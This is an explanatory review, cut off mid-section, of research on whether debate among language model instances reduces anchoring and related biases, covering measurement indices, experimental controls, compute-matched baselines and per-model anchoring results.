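# Whether Debate Between Language Model Instances Corrects Anchoring and Other Biases

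## Anchoring, debate between model instances, and what correction means

Anchoring is the shift of an estimate towards a number merely because the estimator saw that number first. Psychologists have studied it in people for fifty years. Large language models show it too. When a prompt gives a number before a question, the model's answer tends to shift towards that number. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found the effect in all eleven models they tested, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

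One proposed remedy, multi-agent debate, needs no retraining. Several instances of a model, each a separate run with its own context, answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Whether this removes the influence of a planted number, spreads it among the instances, or leaves it about where plain averaging would depends on the question and on which instances saw the number.

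### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink this gap. The gap is about 36% of the distance between the two wheel numbers, a ratio psychologists call the anchoring index.

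They attributed this to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number at hand, move in the right direction and stop too early. People can also produce the starting number themselves. High-school students with five seconds to estimate 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 gave a median of 512, while others who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Each group had apparently anchored on its own first few multiplications. If models work similarly, any figure already in an instance's context could serve as an anchor, including another instance's first answer.

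The psychologists Strack and Mussweiler offer a rival account. The online essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* recounts their question about the year Einstein first visited the United States, where absurd anchors such as 1215 affected estimates as much as sensible ones. A reader's comment below the essay explains their view that considering whether the answer might be near the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and the estimate then rests on that one-sided set of facts. This mechanism would be more worrying for debate, because an anchored instance would pass one-sided reasons to the other instances along with a skewed number.

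Moving towards a number can be reasonable, though. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, contrasts the wheel with the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door, which is a sensible place to start when bidding on a four-bedroom house. The wheel number is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no evidence about the answer, while the neighbour's price is an informative one. Many experimental anchors fall between the two. Collins points out that people asked whether Elvis died before or after the age of 75 may reasonably suppose that the questioner picked 75 for a reason.

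Prompts for models raise the same problem. Huang and colleagues put the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican, where the number is plainly irrelevant. They also asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and a reader could take that figure as a hint. An estimate should not move toward an irrelevant anchor, but it should move some way toward an informative one, depending on how reliable the number is. If the anchor was informative, a discussion that returned a group to its starting estimate would have done harm.

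Random or irrelevant anchors provide the cleanest test of anchoring, but their effect is the least dependable. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering 2,601 effect sizes, puts the overall effect in people at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, but reports reduced or null effects for random numbers. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found no significant effect of irrelevant hints on GPT models, where the ordinary randomness of the answers seemed to outweigh any effect. An experiment on debate therefore has to show that its anchor shifted the answers before it can test whether debate corrects the shift.

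### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most later work follows or varies:

1. Each instance answers the question alone.
2. Each instance then receives the other answers, with the reasoning behind them, and an instruction to reconsider. One version of the prompt reads: "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response".
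3. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT-3.5 and two rounds.
4. A closing rule turns the last set of answers into one. Du and colleagues found that the copies usually converged, and took the majority answer when they did not.

In one of their examples, the instances must find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance correctly answered 595. The other made mistakes in its working and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed part of its working and answered 560, and a round later it changed its answer to 595.

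In that last switch, the instance offered no new calculation and only stated that it agreed with the other one. It may have followed the other instance's reasons, or it may have conformed because the other answer was there and had not changed. Both lead to the same answer here, but they could lead to different answers when a number has been planted. Arithmetic also has steps that a second reader can check, whereas "roughly 45% of UN members, I think" offers much less to check, so success on sums is weak evidence about success on anchored guesses.

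Debate results depend considerably on whether the instances form their opening answers independently. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied debates in which instances speak in turn and found that the first speaker disproportionately influenced the final answer. A stronger model lost much of its advantage when it spoke after weaker ones. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They required every instance to draft its own solution before any contact, and performance rose by up to 3.3%. Neither experiment planted a number, but an opening speaker's numerical estimate is very close to an anchor because the other instances read it before answering.

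A debate can settle on its final answer by consensus, voting or averaging. Under consensus, the discussion continues until enough instances agree. Kaesberg and colleagues tried thresholds of more than half, more than two thirds, and all of them. Under voting, the instances choose among the rival answers at the end. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes some systems that average the instances' answers when the task calls for a numerical score. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found voting clearly better for models of around 8 billion parameters, because the pressure to agree under consensus led them to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was wrong. Models above 30 billion parameters generally did better with consensus.

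The rule for combining answers affects how much anchoring reaches the final number. Suppose one of three instances has drifted 30 points towards a planted number while the other two still agree. Taking the mean moves the final answer by 10 points, while taking the median doesn't move it at all. An experimenter who compares a debate that ends in a vote with an average of undiscussed answers could easily mistake the effect of the vote for an effect of the debate.

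"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety, from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which AI systems argue before a human judge who decides between them. In the procedure described here, the instances revise their own answers to produce the group's final answer, without a judge.

### Copies and mixtures

Most debates use same-model groups, meaning several copies of one model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) raised to get some variety. Du and colleagues also tried a small mixed-model group, which combines different models, by pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard.

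Copies of a model have the same weights and training, so they differ only through chance in the sampling and the text in their contexts. Each answer can be thought of as the truth plus a shared error that every copy makes and an individual error that differs from run to run. Averaging shrinks only the individual error. If the true figure is 30 and three anchored copies answer 43, 45 and 47, their average is 45, and it stays near 45 however many more copies join. A discussion could do better only if some instance came up with a reason to doubt the whole cluster of answers.

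Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that models' errors may not become more varied as the models improve.

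Forecasts show the same thing. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so an event that surprises everybody pushes all their errors the same way. But all three models also leaned towards "yes" on average, which shared surprises alone do not explain very well.

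Studies disagree on whether mixing different models improves debate. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents with different models and different assigned personas outperformed sixteen identical ones. *M3MAD-Bench* found that mixed groups mostly scored between the worst and the best same-model group. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers small models, three-model teams that debated for three rounds did no better than a majority vote over nine answers the same models gave without discussion. All three studies measured accuracy on benchmarks and none planted a number, so applying their results to anchoring is an inference. Anchoring also adds a source of shared error unrelated to training, because a planted number that every member reads pushes even a very diverse group in one direction.

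### Three kinds of question, three tests of correction

For a factual quantity that can be looked up, such as the share of African countries in the UN, correction means that the group's final answer is closer to the truth than its initial answer. It must also be closer than the independent baseline, which is the average or majority of the same number of answers given without discussion. Results on a single question can mislead, because an irrelevant anchor sometimes helps by luck. For example, a model that habitually guesses too low can move closer to the truth after seeing a high number. A sound comparison therefore uses high and low anchors on many questions, and measures both the error and the gap between answers given after high anchors and those given after low ones.

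The probability of an event is harder to score. If an instance gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law before the end of the year and the bill fails, the forecast was not necessarily bad. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Log loss is similar but penalizes confident misses more heavily. Correction here means scoring lower after discussion than the independent baseline.

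When the events are in the past, their outcomes may have been in a model's training data, so a forecasting question may really be a factual one. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked in this way, because all three models were right with extreme confidence.

Some questions call for value judgements, such as how much to spend on a cause. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes an experiment in which Green and colleagues (1998) asked people whether they would accept a policy that cost them a stated sum and saved 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills, and then asked how much they would pay. Higher stated sums led to higher offers. There is no known right amount, so nobody can say which group was closer to it. But an irrelevant number should not affect the answer, so the only available standard for correction is that groups shown high and low figures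 end up naming the same amount. This standard is weak, because a group that always answers zero would meet it.

It also requires an irrelevant number, and a proposed payment may hint at what the policy costs. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, avoided this problem by having 316 people roll dice to produce a price, say whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then name their own minimum. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference well within chance. The participants then traded in groups of two or eight, and afterwards the valuations within each group had drawn closer together, even though there was no anchoring for the market to remove. Agreement at the end of a debate between instances is likewise not evidence that a bias has gone.

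No single experiment has yet measured anchoring before and after discussion on all three kinds of question, so much of the argument relies on related results about accuracy, conformity and other biases. There are three competing views of what discussion does. The hopeful view, which draws on Du and colleagues, is that instances correct a bias by reading one another's reasoning, because one can spot mistakes that another missed. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, supports the opposite view, that copies which move towards each other's answers can turn a modest initial bias into a firm biased consensus within a round or two. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue for a third view in *Debate or Vote*, that most of the benefit comes from pooling several answers and discussion adds little.

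## How a change in bias is measured

All three views are claims about how much a bias changes during a discussion, so testing them takes a measure that an experimenter can apply both before and after. For anchoring the usual one is the anchoring index:

(answer after the high anchor − answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

A value of 0 means that both anchors led to the same answer, and a value of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative value means that the high anchor led to lower answers than the low anchor.

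### The index and its logarithmic form

Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times with each anchor, dropped the highest and lowest 15% of the answers, and put the medians into the formula. Medians suit model output because a few instances that answer in grams instead of kilograms can badly distort a mean. The team counted a question as clearly anchored only if the index exceeded 0.4 and the effect was statistically significant.

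They also dropped the minus sign from negative values, so that opposite effects on different questions would not cancel out. That is reasonable for describing how strongly a model reacts to anchors, but risky in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model is not anchored, and chance alone produces an index of +0.1 on half the questions and −0.1 on the rest. The signed average is 0, but the unsigned average is 0.1. A discussion that only made the answers less variable would lower the unsigned average and so appear to reduce anchoring. Their measure for irrelevant numbers, the average percentage gap between answers with and without the number, has the same flaw, because two answers given without any anchor also differ.

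Ordinary differences mislead when a quantity can span several orders of magnitude. If anchors of 1,000 and 1,000,000 lead to answers of 10,000 and 100,000, the index is only 0.09, although one answer is ten times the other. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, takes the natural logarithm of every number first:

(ln high answer − ln low answer) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

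This version compares ratios instead of distances, and gives 0.33 for the same answers. It suits positive quantities with no upper limit, such as populations, weights and prices. Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, so they are equally far from it on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary index is better for percentages and other scales with fixed ends. It is also the only choice when an answer can be negative or zero, such as an offer of nothing to save seabirds, because those numbers have no logarithm.

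In an invented example of how the index works before and after a discussion, the anchors are 50 and 200, so they are 150 apart.

| | Answer after 50 | Answer after 200 | Index | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 80 | 140 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After discussion | 85 | 130 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Asked again, no discussion | 84 | 132 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The anchoring index falls from 0.40 to 0.32 when the instances answer a second time without seeing each other's answers. Discussion accounts for a further drop of 0.02. An experimenter with only the first two rows would attribute the whole reduction, a quarter of the anchoring, to discussion.

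### Controls

A sound test also needs a condition without an anchor, because the index does not show where the answers would otherwise have been. If the instances in the example answer 100 without an anchor, each anchor has pulled them 40% of the way towards itself. If they answer 135, the low anchor has pulled them 65% of the way and the high one only 8%. A discussion that left both groups at 140 would bring the index to 0, the score for no anchoring, even if both groups would have answered 100 without an anchor.

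Jhang's experiment includes this condition and presents the same high and low numbers both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as figures from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for sourced numbers shows whether a model distinguishes irrelevant anchors from informative ones. The comparison only works on questions the model can't answer, since a model that knows the answer has good reason to ignore both numbers. A preliminary check for known answers led Jhang to drop the planned anchoring tests for three of six setups, one running a GPT-6.1 model and two running Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suitable factual questions become harder to find as models learn more facts.

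The re-asking control matters because models often change their answers without any outside influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They then ran three follow-ups on the questions on which the copies disagreed, each starting from the same opening answers. The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider alone, 47% when shown the other copies' answers, and 51% when shown the others' reasoning as well. Much of the 51% therefore can't be attributed to discussion. The 37% is probably higher than it would be across all questions, because identical copies tend to disagree on the questions where their answers are least stable.

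Models also differ in how often they change their answers when they reconsider alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so a re-asking result from one model cannot serve as the control for another.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues found that a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of GPT-4o's answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. A debate prompt normally asks for an updated answer, so if the control used a gentler request, changes caused by the wording would be mistaken for effects of discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) avoids this by giving the control the same revision prompt as the debate, including the instance's own previous answer, and leaving out only the other instances'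 responses.

That experiment also has a condition meant to show whether a change comes from the content of the other responses or just from adding text to the prompt. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a similar check, replacing another instance's argument with filler of the same length. Anchoring experiments especially need this check because a long exchange puts a lot of text between the planted number and the final answer, which might weaken the number's effect whatever the text is about. The filler would have to contain no numbers, or it would introduce new anchors.

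*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) shows how much a control can change the conclusion when the answers are probabilities. In its experiment, eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters each saw a chat history in which they appeared to have already given a probability for some claim, then read another participant's probability and answered again. If the models were averaging the two figures, the new answer would lie between them. Llama-3.1-8B's answer fell outside that range 41.4% of the time. However, the models also drifted when no other participant appeared. Only 3.7% of Llama's answers left the range in the direction opposite to that drift, so the drift could explain most of the rest. Without this control, the 41.4% would look like a strong reaction to the other participant.

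The independent baseline separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers. Suppose that one of three instances sees the anchors in the invented example and answers 80 after the low anchor and 140 after the high one, while the other two see no number and answer 100. The average of the three answers is 93 after the low anchor and 113 after the high one, so the index drops from 0.40 for the anchored instance to 0.13 for the group without any discussion. With the median, it drops to 0. Discussion can be credited with reducing bias only if a debate lowers the index further than combining independent answers does.

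The baseline should also have as much computation as the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that cost as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as one debate. With K instances, T rounds including the opening one, and r for the answer's share of the tokens in a single question-and-answer call, the number is

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

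Three instances debating for three rounds write nine answers. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 15 rather than nine, because the instances also have to read each other's answers. Resources often can't be matched exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting communication with a gain only if the debate beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. Under the same rule, a baseline that does equally well with no more resources than the debate is enough to rule out such a gain.

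The choice of baseline changes many published results. Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-instance system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared or reversed when the baseline was several independently sampled answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks but did no better than nine answers produced without discussion. The nine answers used as many model calls as the debate but fewer tokens, so under the one-directional rule, debate's failure to beat them counts against it. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched token budgets and found that independent sampling equalled or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings.

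These comparisons are about accuracy, which needs its own score because it can change independently of anchoring. Suppose the true value in the invented example is 100. Answers of 80 and 140 are wrong by 30 on average and give an index of 0.40. If a discussion moved them to 160 and 190, the index would halve to 0.20, but the average error would rise to 75. Accuracy can also improve while the index stays the same, if a model starts with a general tendency to guess too high. If its answers fell from 180 and 240 to 80 and 140, the average error would drop from 110 to 30, but the index would still be 0.40.

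Individual and group scores can also differ. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies that read the others' reasoning were right on 45.9% of the disputed questions, compared with 42.2% for copies that reconsidered alone. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, although exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. An anchoring experiment should therefore report the index for both the individual instances and the group's final answer.

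### The consistency rate and its noise

Many experiments on other biases have no numerical answer to put in an index. For instance, a model may act as a judge and choose the better of two texts. The experimenter makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping the order of the texts, and measures the share of judgements that stay the same. This is the consistency rate, which *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) uses to study groups of judges.

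The consistency rate is also affected by judgements that change by chance. Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.9, and the change to the prompt has no effect. Two runs agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If the judge picks A with probability 0.8, they agree 68% of the time. A discussion that made a group slightly less decisive could therefore lower its consistency rate by 14 percentage points without adding any bias.

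A biased judge can also have a higher consistency rate than an unbiased one. If a judge picks A with probability 0.99 before the irrelevant change and 0.90 after it, the change has a real effect on the judge, yet its consistency rate is 89%, compared with 82% for the unbiased judge.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely output, does not remove the noise. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated identical judgements ten times at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A consistency rate of 95% might therefore reflect bias in one judge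 and only noise in another.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a few unstable questions produced most of the variation. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first one, so part of the 13.6% is position bias rather than noise. The answers in each pair were chosen to be closely matched, and judges would probably be more consistent on easier comparisons.

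To separate bias from noise, researchers can also run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and compare the consistency rate with the agreement among those runs. They can also count how many judgements change in each direction. Noise changes judgements in both directions when a judge is undecided, whereas a bias moves more of them towards whatever the altered prompt favours. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

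An experimenter with access to a model's internal probabilities does not need to sample its answers. Dhayalkar computed each stated probability from the likelihoods the model gave to every possible two-digit answer, and repeated readings differed by no more than 0.005. Commercial models often do not expose enough of these likelihoods for the method to work.

### One effect, 2,430 specifications

Even with good controls, the result can depend on choices that seem minor when an experimenter makes them. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested anchoring with every combination of

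- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts, which gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive, or did neither
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor, as a comparison question, embedded in the text, or as an incidental detail
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, keeping or excluding them.

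That makes 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The values ranged from clearly negative, through zero, to more than 1. Vaccaro puts the usual range in people at 0.3 to 0.6, so a researcher could have picked defensible settings and reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or reverse anchoring. The researcher could even have found three models from different families that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

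Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are anchored in general. Some of the spread must be noise, since each index rests on a single question, and half of the specifications differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers. A wide spread is also compatible with a solid average effect. But the exercise does undermine any conclusion drawn from one prompt and a few questions. It also shows that dropping the minus sign would turn every case of reverse anchoring into evidence of ordinary anchoring.

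Debate adds further choices. Three group sizes, three numbers of rounds and three closing rules would multiply the 2,430 specifications by 27, to 65,610. As a safeguard, Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, exact prompts, models and analysis before collecting data. They can also preregister a whole set of specifications and commit to reporting all of them.

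### An experiment that would settle the matter

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several conditions, could separate the three views of discussion. It would vary four things:

- whether all the instances see the anchor, only one does, or none does
- whether the question concerns a fact, a probability or a value
- whether the instances discuss their answers or are merely asked again
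- whether the group consists of copies or of different models.

This gives 36 combinations, and each one with an anchor needs a high-anchor and a low-anchor version. As in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the discussion and the re-asking should start from the same opening answers, so that neither has a better start by chance. In mixed groups, each model in turn should be the one shown the anchor, because some models are easier to anchor than others. The average and median of the opening answers would show the effect of pooling alone, and extra independent answers would let the baseline use as many tokens as the debate.

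The anchoring index applies to all three kinds of question, and answers about facts and probabilities are also scored for accuracy. Value questions have only the index, so the anchor-free groups are especially important there. They would show whether a discussion closed the gap by pushing every answer to zero.

If debate corrects bias, the index should be lower after discussion than after re-asking, even when every instance saw the anchor. If bias spreads, then in groups where only one of the three instances saw the anchor, the other two should start with an index near zero and end with a higher one. If discussion adds little beyond averaging, the group's final index should be close to that of its pooled opening answers.

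Small effects would take many runs to detect. The 0.02 in the invented example amounts to a difference of 3 units between two gaps. If single answers have a standard deviation of 20, it would take about 700 independent runs for each anchor in each condition to make that difference twice its standard error. The main experiment would need about 270,000 model calls, not counting the extra baseline answers, if it used 100 questions of each kind, ten repetitions, three instances per group and one round of discussion or re-asking. That is less than four times the 73,080 exchanges that Dhayalkar ran with small models on a single consumer graphics card.

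## How strongly single models are anchored

Debate can correct only the anchoring that its member models already show, and how much they show varies widely. A planted number often has no effect when a model knows the fact in question, but a model that can only guess at a quantity sometimes gives the planted number as its answer.

### Eleven models, two procedures

Huang and colleagues made the widest comparison of models, using two procedures from psychology. They first built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 generated candidates, and human annotators kept those whose answers models were unlikely to know.

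Sixty of the questions use a two-step procedure. The model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then answers the question itself with that exchange still in its context. Doing this with a high and a low number gives the anchoring index. The other 40 questions come after an irrelevant number, such as a slot-machine result. The team counted one of these 40 questions as anchored if the answers with and without the number differed by more than 20% on average and the difference was statistically significant.

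| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions clearly anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
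| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Experiments on people usually give an index between 0.4 and 0.6. Four of the models fall inside that range, two small ones lie just above it, and five lie below. The two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, have the lowest indices, 0.28 and 0.32, but each was still clearly anchored on about a third of the two-step questions. Part of both indices may be noise, because the team dropped the minus signs before averaging.

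Most of these models are now old. Jhang tested newer ones on 30 of 50 questions from SynAnchors, with random numbers as the irrelevant anchors. Qwen3-8B had a logarithmic index of about 0.95, so the ratio between its answers nearly matched the ratio between the two anchors. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Formal tests on gpt-oss-120b and Sonnet 5.5 detected no anchoring by these random numbers, though a small effect is still possible.

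Given the result for gpt-oss-120b, it is too early to conclude that anchoring is a weakness of small models and is going away.

### Known facts and guesses

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also tested gpt-oss-120b, using general-knowledge questions and questions about invented quantities. The median index was exactly 0 on general knowledge. On the invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model's answers were close to the anchor. Naming the anchoring test in the prompt raised the index slightly. In the human data that the paper uses for comparison, the index is about 0.49, because people often partly know an answer and rely on the anchor for the rest.

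Returning the anchor may be reasonable here, because when a prompt asks about something that does not exist and contains one number, that number is the only evidence available. According to the paper, separating bias from sensible use of a hint would require questions whose answers the model knows to varying degrees.

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) came closer to this by measuring confidence before introducing any anchor. They tested three versions each of a Llama and a Qwen model, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The 50 questions came from earlier experiments on people. One was how old Gandhi was when he died, preceded by a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. They computed the probability of each of nine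 possible answers rather than letting the models write freely.

Confidence was the highest probability that a model gave to any answer when the prompt had no anchor. Accuracy was how close the model's average estimate was to the truth. More confident models shifted less, and accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for confidence. A model that is almost sure of a wrong age for Gandhi should therefore resist an anchor from the slot machine about as well as one that is almost sure of the right age.

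The link between confidence and movement was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with 0.04 less movement, on a scale from 0, where the anchor changes no probabilities, to 1, where it moves all the probability to other answers. The link was stronger in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the base models, and the main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

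Part of the link between confidence and resistance to anchoring may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor cuts the odds on a model's favourite answer to a third. If the answer's probability started at 50%, it would fall to 25%, but if it started at 98%, it would fall only to about 94%. The anchor could therefore have the same internal effect on a confident model as on an unsure one, even though the confident model would appear to resist it. This hardly matters for a debate, since other instances see only the answer.

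The measure also counts every change in the probabilities, including changes away from the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the estimate on 78–86% of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 50–64%. Some of the movement after low anchors was therefore a reaction to the extra sentence and had little to do with the number's size. High anchors also had the larger effect overall, so a debate experiment that used only high anchors would probably exaggerate anchoring.

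These results suggest that anchors should pull uncertain estimates further than known facts. This is still a prediction, because Owusu and Feldman asked only factual questions and nobody in these experiments compared the same anchors on facts, forecasts and value judgements. If it is right, debate among copies would have the most anchoring to correct on the questions the copies know least about, and a copy that does not know the answer is poorly placed to tell another that its figure is too high.

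### How the number arrives

The SynAnchors table shows that the way an anchor is presented matters. GPT-4o was clearly anchored on 37% of the questions that asked for a comparison with the anchor and on 13% of those that included an irrelevant number. The two procedures used different questions and thresholds, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, a gap in this direction makes sense, because a model can take the number in a comparison question as a hint.

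In 2026, Borjigin and colleagues published AnchorBench, a benchmark for anchoring in language models. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests them across several pathways in the prompt. An average over all these conditions would mix reasonable use of a hint with bias.

In a debate, a model encounters numbers in another participant's messages. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation, simulated price negotiations, in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They instructed the models playing sellers to use anchoring and found that it influenced models much as it influences people. According to Jhang, reasoning models were less susceptible. A seller's price is partly informative, as another instance's estimate would be, so not all of the anchor's influence is bias.

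The order of documents can affect a model's answer even when no number is involved. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, call the effect of the first document "anchoring". They invented small collections of documents and asked ten models questions such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. In that collection, three documents support the correct answer, Ines Ashdown; two support Maren Morrow; and the rest are irrelevant.

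In the active condition, the model has a search tool and a tool that opens documents, and it can use them up to three times in total. The first search returns short excerpts from three documents, one supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer, and one neutral. Xiao and Yu ran every question twice, changing only whether the wrong or the right document appeared higher in the results. In the passive condition, the model has no tools, and the prompt contains all five relevant documents in full, with a wrong or a right one first and the others shuffled.

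The score is how much more often a model adopted the wrong answer when the wrong document came first:

| Model | Active condition (percentage points) | Passive condition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 |
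| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 |

Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect in the passive condition. In the active condition, even the direction of Fable 5's effect is uncertain because of missing responses. GLM-5 scored low partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of its active runs.

Xiao and Yu caution that the conditions differ in more than who does the searching. Much of the contrast may come from how many documents the model sees. A model that sees all five can count three against two, while one that searches once and opens two results has one document on each side and no obvious basis for choosing between them except their order. The active condition may therefore mostly show how models break ties. That fits the finding about confidence, but it is weak evidence of how far an irrelevant number would move a numerical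 estimate.

When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it never opened the right document, and in none of the 58 runs in which it opened it. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. The models chose what to open, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. Still, a debate shows every instance the opposing answer, which should help with errors like Opus 5's and help much less with errors like MiniMax's.

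### Where anchoring happens in the network

Researchers have also used activation patching to look for anchoring inside models. They run a model with and without the anchor, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and check how much of the difference between the two answers this accounts for.

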